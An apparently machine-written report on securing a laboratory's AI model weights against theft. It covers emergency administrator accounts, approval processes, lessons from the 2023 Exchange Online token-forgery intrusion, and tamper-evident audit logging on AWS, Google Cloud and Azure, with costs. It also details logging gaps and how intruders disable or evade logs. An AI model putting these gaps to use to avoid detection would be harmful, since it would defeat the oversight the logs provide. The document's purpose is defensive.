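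Anyone who controls approvers' logins can also defeat the approval process. In AWS's service, an administrator of the sign-in system could have reset an approver's credentials and voted in their place. In February, AWS (2026) began emailing approvers a one-time code for each vote to prevent this. The code does not help if the same administrator controls the email system, so a laboratory should assign approvers' accounts and mailboxes to different administrators.

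### Separate devices for administrators

Top-level administrators need a separate computer for administrative work, with no email or general web browsing. If a phishing message infects their ordinary laptop, the intruder will find no administrator session there to steal.

The sign-in rules should name those few computers. Storm-0501 got past its victim's device rule because a server in the office network also satisfied it. On Azure, Microsoft advises that Global Administrator accounts exist only in the cloud, with no ties to the office directory, and that every privileged user already have MFA registered. Either measure would have blocked the group's route through the second tenant.

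### How many break-glass identities, and where to keep the keys

The stricter these rules are, the more likely they are to lock out the laboratory's own staff. A break-glass identity is an emergency administrator login for when normal sign-in fails.

Microsoft describes several ways an organization can lose administrator access. Its identity provider might go down, a phone network outage might block MFA codes, or the last administrator might leave. Access can also be lost if every administrator role requires approval but nobody holds an active role that can approve requests.

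Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts that exist only in the cloud. They should sign in with a hardware passkey or a certificate, and the method should differ from the one everyday administrators use, so that one fault does not lock out both groups. The keys should be kept in fireproof safes at separate locations, where several authorized people can reach them.

Some organizations used to rely on a long password in an envelope for their emergency accounts. NVISO's *Emergency accounts last call* (2024) explains that this no longer works at Microsoft's administration portals, which began requiring MFA from all users, including emergency accounts, on October 15, 2024.

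A laboratory worried about insiders should also make sure that nobody can use an emergency account alone. Hardware keys can require a PIN, so one group could know the PIN and another could open the safe that holds the key. Each safe needs its own pair of groups nearby, because requiring people from two continents could prolong an outage.

Shared accounts make it harder to tell who did something. Microsoft also allows individual emergency accounts, which improve accountability and let administrators work from remote locations, but also let each holder act alone.

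### Which policies must exempt them

Azure's sign-in rules are called Conditional Access policies. The emergency accounts must be exempt from every policy that could block or restrict their sign-in, including policies about devices and locations. A policy that only reports what it would have blocked needs no exemption.

Emergency accounts should hold the Global Administrator role permanently, because a role that needs activation might be unavailable in an emergency. Automatic cleanup must also skip these accounts, because they look unused most of the time. Microsoft's cleanup after the Midnight Blizzard attack, for example, targeted unused identities.

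AWS customers can create an emergency role that does not depend on their usual sign-in service and keep the management account's root user as a last resort. If the laboratory has an SCP that blocks requests from outside its private network, the policy should exempt the emergency role. Otherwise, a network failure could block the people trying to fix it.

The laboratory can keep the emergency role subject to the rules that protect the weights, because repairing routes, permissions and guardrails does not require decrypting a checkpoint. Someone who can edit the guardrails could still eventually remove that restriction. This separation is harder to maintain on Azure, where a Global Administrator can take control of every subscription.

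### Alarms and rehearsals

Any sign-in to an emergency account should raise an alarm. Microsoft recommends a critical alert for any such sign-in, sent to other administrators by email and text message. On AWS, the activity log records the root user's sign-ins and the short root sessions as different events, so the laboratory needs alerts for both. Google recommends an alert whenever someone changes an access policy, which would also reveal a super administrator taking control of a project.

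After each use, a review team checks whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and whether the actions in the logs match the reason given. Someone with top-level rights can do a great deal before anyone responds to the alarm, so the alarm mainly shortens an intrusion, and preventing one depends mostly on the safe.

Microsoft recommends a drill at least every 90 days and after changes to staff or the company's subscriptions. During the drill, authorized staff sign in, complete an administrative task and confirm that the alarm goes off. They also check that nobody has registered a personal phone for the account and update the list of people allowed to use it. The safe's combination should change when someone with access leaves.

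Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* also recommends replacing the credentials every 90 days. This is compatible with the advice that emergency credentials should not expire, because staff replace them on a schedule and test the new ones, whereas an automatic expiry could go unnoticed until an emergency.

Microsoft advises telling security monitoring staff about a drill beforehand. This avoids a false alarm, but it does not test how they would respond to a real emergency. An occasional drill that only their manager knows about would test their response.

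Approvers also need rehearsals, since they may change jobs or stop reading requests. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test votes that show which approvers still respond. If the laboratory keeps backups in a vault that opens only with the approval team's consent, AWS recommends practising recovery by requesting access from a test account and restoring from the vault.

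### Lockout during a training run

A break-glass account resembles the account Storm-0501 exploited in that it is rarely used, may belong to no particular person, and always has the highest rights. It is safer because it exists only in the cloud and already has a hardware key registered, but it is exempt from other sign-in rules, so anyone who gains control of it can bypass those rules at any time.

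The alternative is to risk a lockout. A training run can continue while no administrator can sign in, because the machines already have their roles and AWS renews their credentials automatically. The lockout becomes a serious problem if something else fails at the same time, such as a policy change that stops the job from saving checkpoints.

The intruder in the Sysdig case rented a machine with eight GPUs for $32.77 an hour. At that price, leaving a cluster of 1,000 such machines idle wastes about $33,000 an hour, or $786,000 a day. Newer machines cost more. A company can afford to spend an hour fetching a key from a safe, but not to wait a day for someone to fly in with it. Permanently losing a frontier model's weights would be far worse than either delay.

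This favors keeping break-glass identities but making them slightly slow to use. The laboratory should have a safe within an hour's reach of the on-call engineers, and nobody should leave an emergency session open as a precaution. Smaller failures, such as a bad bucket policy, should be fixed with more limited measures, such as the 15-minute root session.

Some administrators want another backup in case no user can sign in. *Service Principal as a ‘Plan B’ emergency access break-glass account* (2025) discusses giving the Global Administrator role to an application. The application's private key would be on a hardware device, every sign-in would trigger an immediate alert, and a separate check would confirm that the alerts still work. The post's online poll drew 817 votes and found no consensus.

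The application is probably not worth the extra risk for a laboratory with two tested keys in two safes, because it would add another permanent top-level identity of the kind that Midnight Blizzard looked for in Microsoft's test tenant. It makes more sense for a company that cannot quickly get help from its provider, where a lockout could last for days.

The best time to reduce both risks is before a long run. Administrators can rehearse emergency access, confirm that approvers respond, and test new guardrails while a mistake would still do little harm. Once the run starts, they can postpone changes to sign-in rules and guardrails, except urgent security fixes.

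## The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion and protected audit logs

In 2023 a hacking group read US officials' email using sign-in tokens it had forged. Alarms on administrators' logins are little use against this kind of intrusion, because the intruder never logs in. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid extra for a detailed log of access to its mailboxes.

### A signing key from 2016

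The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major incidents for the US government.

When a user signs in to Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, Microsoft's identity system issues a token signed with a secret key, and the email service checks the signature. A group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators linked to China, had obtained one of these keys, so it could make its own tokens without a password. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the token check meant it also worked for organizations. The group could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

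Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. The company was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after a large outage linked to that work. It had no system to alert staff to old keys that were still valid.

The intrusion affected 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

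### How the State Department noticed

The State Department's security staff used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to messages in a mailbox. They had worked out which applications normally opened the department's mailboxes and written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when the pattern changed. The rule raised several alerts on June 16, 2023.

At the time, Microsoft provided this log only with its premium licenses, and few if any of the other victims had it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later reproduced most of the group's method and concluded that the group could not have read the mail without leaving entries in the log, even with a forged token that passed the identity check.

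Buying the log helped only if someone analyzed it, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organizations did so in detail because the log is so large. The State Department's detection rule had also raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged this time could have been normal, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or broken into devices, and took ten days to discover the forged tokens. On Microsoft's early advice, British investigators spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices, which turned out to be irrelevant.

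### What the missing logs left unknown

Microsoft turned on the detailed log for victims without premium licenses, but it could not provide older records because it had never collected them. The Commerce Department first heard that the group had taken its data on June 21. Logs that Microsoft provided later showed access from June 6, but Commerce never received a complete set. British investigators could not verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the British victims had no detailed logs either.

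The start date of the intrusion is uncertain too. Microsoft gave it as May 15, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier, before the period covered by the logs, which Microsoft normally kept for 30 days.

The most serious gap is that Microsoft had no logs showing how or when Storm-0558 stole the key. It investigated 46 theories, and in a September 2023 post it published the most likely one, that the key had leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft soon realized that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the post until March 2024. Without logs of the theft, neither Microsoft nor its customers could be sure that the route used to steal the key was closed.

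An AI laboratory that discovers that a model has been stolen could face the same questions about which checkpoints the thief copied, when, and with whose credentials. To answer them, it needs logs that were already being recorded when the theft happened.

The board recommended that cloud providers log all access to signing keys and keep those logs while a key is in use and for at least two years afterward. It also wanted providers to log every access to customers' business data, including their own access, give customers those logs at no extra charge, and keep them for at least six months.

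### The logs Microsoft made available

In July 2023 Microsoft promised to give standard customers the email-access log and more than 30 other types of log that had been reserved for premium customers. It also doubled the standard retention period to 180 days, according to its *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*. Premium customers still get longer retention.

The rollout took longer than that announcement suggested. In May 2024, *Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit* (arishojaswi, 2024) announced a public preview of the last 19 log types, including MailItemsAccessed. Administrators who had changed a mailbox's default audit settings might have to change them again before the new records appeared.

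CISA reported that Microsoft agreed to turn on the logs automatically for US federal agencies. In January 2025, CISA published a guide to using them (CISA, 2025). Two types of log, which record what someone searches for in mailboxes and in shared files, were still off by default, and Microsoft strongly recommended turning them on. An intruder looking for keys or training methods in a laboratory's office systems would probably search both mailboxes and shared files.

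### What AWS records by default

AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, divides activity into types. Management events are mostly changes to resources and permissions. Data events are operations on what a resource contains, such as reading a file in a bucket. Network activity events are calls to AWS services through a private endpoint.

| Action | Type of event | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Change a bucket's policy | Management | Yes |
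| Share a disk snapshot with another account | Management | Yes |
| Read a checkpoint from a bucket | Data | No |
| Read a disk snapshot directly, block by block | Data | No |
| Call a storage service through a private endpoint | Network activity | No |
| Open a checkpoint on a shared file system, or send it to a web server | None, because the program does not call AWS's management interfaces | No |

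AWS keeps management events for 90 days by default, and customers view them one region at a time. AWS's *Logging data events* states that customers have to turn on data events and pay for them. With the default settings, a laboratory can therefore find out who gave a role access to the weights but not whether the role then copied them.

Encryption can leave indirect evidence that files were read. If a laboratory encrypts its weights with a key it controls in AWS, reading a file normally requires a call to the key service, and CloudTrail treats that call as a management event. But a common cost-saving setting lets the storage service reuse keys, so many reads may produce only one such call. Records of these calls are therefore useful but can't replace logs of the reads themselves.

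An intruder's attempt to upload weights to an outside bucket is also easy to miss. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, if the private endpoint's policy denies the request, neither the requester nor the bucket's owner gets a CloudTrail record. The endpoint's owner can get one by turning on network activity events. The laboratory should do this for its training network, because a denied upload to an outside bucket is one of the clearest signs of a theft in progress.

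### Building a log that an intruder cannot erase

In the SCARLETEEL break-in, the intruder turned off some of the victim's logs. The example laboratory on AWS can make this much harder with five measures:

| Measure | Does it prevent deletion of stored logs? | Does it reveal alteration? |
|---|---|---|
| Organization-wide trail | No, but member accounts cannot turn it off | No |
| Separate log account | Yes, against intruders in other member accounts | No |
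| Write-once retention | Yes, until the retention period ends | No, but it preserves the original |
| Signed digest files | No | Yes, if someone checks them |
| Policies against switching off logs | No, but they keep new records coming | No |

A trail is a setting that makes AWS CloudTrail deliver events to a storage bucket. The organization's management account can create one trail that applies to every member account. Member accounts can see this trail but cannot change or delete it, so an intruder with full rights in the training account cannot turn it off. The trail should cover all regions, including those the laboratory does not use, because an intruder may start machines in a region that nobody monitors.

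The trail also needs to include reads of the weights. These settings record all management events, plus reads and writes in two buckets:

```json
[
  {
    "Name": "Changes to resources",
    "FieldSelectors": [
      { "Field": "eventCategory", "Equals": ["Management"] }
    ]
  },
  {
    "Name": "Weights buckets",
    "FieldSelectors": [
      { "Field": "eventCategory", "Equals": ["Data"] },
      { "Field": "resources.type", "Equals": ["AWS::S3::Object"] },
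      { "Field": "resources.ARN", "StartsWith": [
          "arn:aws:s3:::example-checkpoints/",
          "arn:aws:s3:::example-releases/"
      ] }
    ]
  }
]
```

If an engineer creates a third bucket for weights, somebody has to add it to this list.

AWS recommends sending logs to a dedicated bucket in a separate log account, so that training and weights administrators have no rights over the records of their own actions. The log account's administrators could still delete log files, and a mistake in the bucket's policy could stop CloudTrail from delivering new ones.

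S3 Object Lock is a bucket setting that prevents users from deleting or overwriting a stored version of a file before a set date. In governance mode, users with a special permission can remove the lock. The laboratory should use compliance mode for its logs, because then nobody can remove the lock, not even the account's root user.

In compliance mode, a laboratory that accidentally sets a retention period of 100 years cannot shorten it for files already stored, so engineers should first test the setting with a period of one day. For weights, a sensible period would be as long as the model is in use plus two years, following the board's advice on signing keys. The only way around the lock is to close the log account, which can be done from the management account.

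Every hour, CloudTrail delivers a digest file that lists the log files from the past hour with a hash of each. AWS signs the digest with a private key that customers do not have. Each digest also contains the signature of the one before it, which links them in a chain.

Suppose an intruder copies a checkpoint and later gains access to the log bucket, which has no write-once lock. If they edit the log file to remove the record of the copy, its hash no longer matches the one in the digest. If they change the digest to match, its signature is no longer valid. If they delete both files, the next digest still refers to the deleted digest.

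AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that turning on log file validation only produces the digests, and that the customer has to run the check. AWS's standard tool works backward from the newest digest and reports any period it can't verify. It checks only log files listed in a digest, so it does not flag a forged file added to the bucket. AWS says the tool also cannot check moved or downloaded logs, and that customers need to write their own tool for those.

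An intruder who can change the trail's settings could also interrupt the chain of digest files by turning off log file validation. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* gives the example of a customer who turns validation off at noon on January 2 and back on at noon on January 10. No digest covers the log files delivered in those eight days, and the first new digest has no link to an earlier one. An investigator can see the gap but cannot prove that the files from that period are unaltered.

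The management account can appoint up to three delegated administrators for CloudTrail. They can change or delete the organization's trail from member accounts, according to AWS's *Creating a trail for an organization*. A service control policy (SCP) can block them from stopping the trail, deleting it or turning off log file validation.

The policy should also protect the settings that choose which data events to record. If someone removed the weights buckets from those settings, the trail would still look healthy and deliver files every few minutes, but it would no longer record reads of the weights. In the log account, a similar policy should protect the log bucket's own policy.

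AWS warns that its ready-made full-access policy for CloudTrail lets users disable the most important auditing functions, and advises customers to give it to as few people as possible. SCPs do not apply to the management account, so its administrators can still turn off the trail. But they cannot quickly erase the locked records of earlier activity or of their own change.

### The same log on Google Cloud and Azure

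| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to resources | Recorded; kept 90 days by default | Recorded; kept 400 days | Recorded; kept 90 days |
| Reads of stored files | Off by default | Off by default | Off by default |
| Central collection | Organization-wide trail | Log sink for the whole organization | A setting on each subscription and storage account, which Azure Policy can apply |
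| Write-once storage | Object Lock in compliance mode | Locked log bucket | Locked immutability policy |
| Signed chain that customers can check | Hourly digests | None built in | None built in |

None of the three clouds logs reads of stored files until the customer turns that logging on, which is the main weakness of all three. Google Cloud has the best default for logging changes, because it keeps the logs for more than a year and customers cannot turn off this logging or delete the logs.

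Google Cloud's read logs have two exceptions that matter for model weights. Administrators can exempt particular identities from logging, so a reviewer should check the list of exemptions as well as the main setting. Google Cloud also does not log reads of publicly accessible files. If an engineer made a checkpoint bucket public by mistake, the laboratory could not use these logs to find out who had downloaded from it.

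On Azure, the laboratory must turn on read logging separately for each storage account. It should use Azure Policy to do this for new accounts, because an account that somebody forgets may hold a stray copy of the weights. Read logs are especially important on Azure because the platform keeps no list of the storage tokens that engineers have signed with an account key.

Of the three, only AWS gives customers a ready-made way to prove that a log file has not changed since delivery. On the other two, the laboratory can export logs to locked storage, which prevents alteration after the files arrive. The laboratory could also compute its own hashes and store them with another provider.

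### The cost of logging every read

AWS charges $0.10 for every 100,000 data events it delivers to a bucket. Suppose the laboratory's jobs make 100,000 reads a second across all its storage, mostly of training data:

```
100,000 reads per second × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 billion reads per day
8.64 billion ÷ 100,000 × $0.10            = $8,640 per day
```

That is about $3.2 million a year, not counting log storage. It is only about 1 percent of the cost of renting 1,000 eight-GPU machines, which is $786,000 a day at the price in the Sysdig case. But a team that runs thousands of small experiments might reasonably decide it does not need a permanent record of every piece of training data it loads.

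Logging only the buckets that hold model weights is far cheaper. Programs usually move large files in pieces, and each piece counts as an event, so moving a 2-terabyte model in 64-megabyte pieces creates 31,250 events.

| Activity in the weights buckets | Events per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Save a checkpoint every ten minutes | 4.5 million | $4.50 |
| Load a full model 1,000 times | 31.25 million | $31.25 |
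| Total | 35.75 million | $35.75 |

This comes to about $13,000 a year, or 0.4 percent of the cost of logging everything. The price would rise if the pieces were smaller or if the same read were recorded in two accounts, since AWS can deliver a data event to both the caller and the bucket's owner. Even at several times the price, the laboratory has no good financial reason to leave these reads unrecorded.

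For another $0.03 per 100,000 events, AWS produces five-minute summaries that show how often programs use each resource. For the weights buckets, this adds about $11 a day. A sudden rise in reads is much easier to spot in the summaries than in millions of separate entries.

Network activity events cost the same as data events, so logging all of the training network's storage traffic could add another $8,640 a day. The laboratory can log only refused requests instead. This is enough if the endpoint's policy already limits traffic to approved buckets, because requests to any other bucket are refused.

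### Delays, gaps and ignored alarms

CloudTrail typically delivers an event within five minutes. In that time, a thief with a 10-gigabit connection can copy 375 gigabytes, nearly a fifth of a 2-terabyte model. If the laboratory limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, the thief gets less than 4 gigabytes before the first record arrives.

Some actions leave no record even when the customer has turned on every log. The Entra ID flaw of July 2025 would have let an attacker read another customer's directory without an entry in that customer's logs. Reads from a training machine's memory never appear in CloudTrail, so an intruder can take the weights from there without accessing the bucket or appearing in its log. The laboratory needs sensors on the machines and records of network traffic to detect that kind of theft.

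Providers can also lose logs. In September 2024, a bug in Microsoft's collection software left some customers' security logs incomplete for more than two weeks. Write-once storage and signatures cannot protect records that never arrive. After an interruption, AWS tries to deliver the missing digests later, possibly out of order, so the chain can look broken for a while even if no one has tampered with it.

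A laboratory should set an alarm for missing logs. The digests suit this because CloudTrail produces one every hour even when there is no activity, but delivers ordinary log files only when there is some. If two hours pass without a digest, an engineer should find out why.

Finally, someone has to act on the alarms. Microsoft's scanner had found the public link to its researchers' storage account, but the company dismissed the finding as a false positive. State's staff could have dismissed the Big Yellow Taxi alert for the same reason, but they acted on it.

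A laboratory can write a similar rule for its weights, with fewer false alarms because only a handful of programs should read them. A read by anything else should trigger an immediate call to the engineer on duty. An intruder who has taken over an approved program would not trigger this rule, so a second rule should compare reads with the job scheduler's records. If a training role reads an entire checkpoint when no job has started or recovered from a crash, someone may be copying it.

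The laboratory can test both rules with a decoy checkpoint that contains random numbers. Every few weeks, without telling the security team, a manager has someone read the decoy from an account whose owner should have no need for it, and measures how long the team takes to call.
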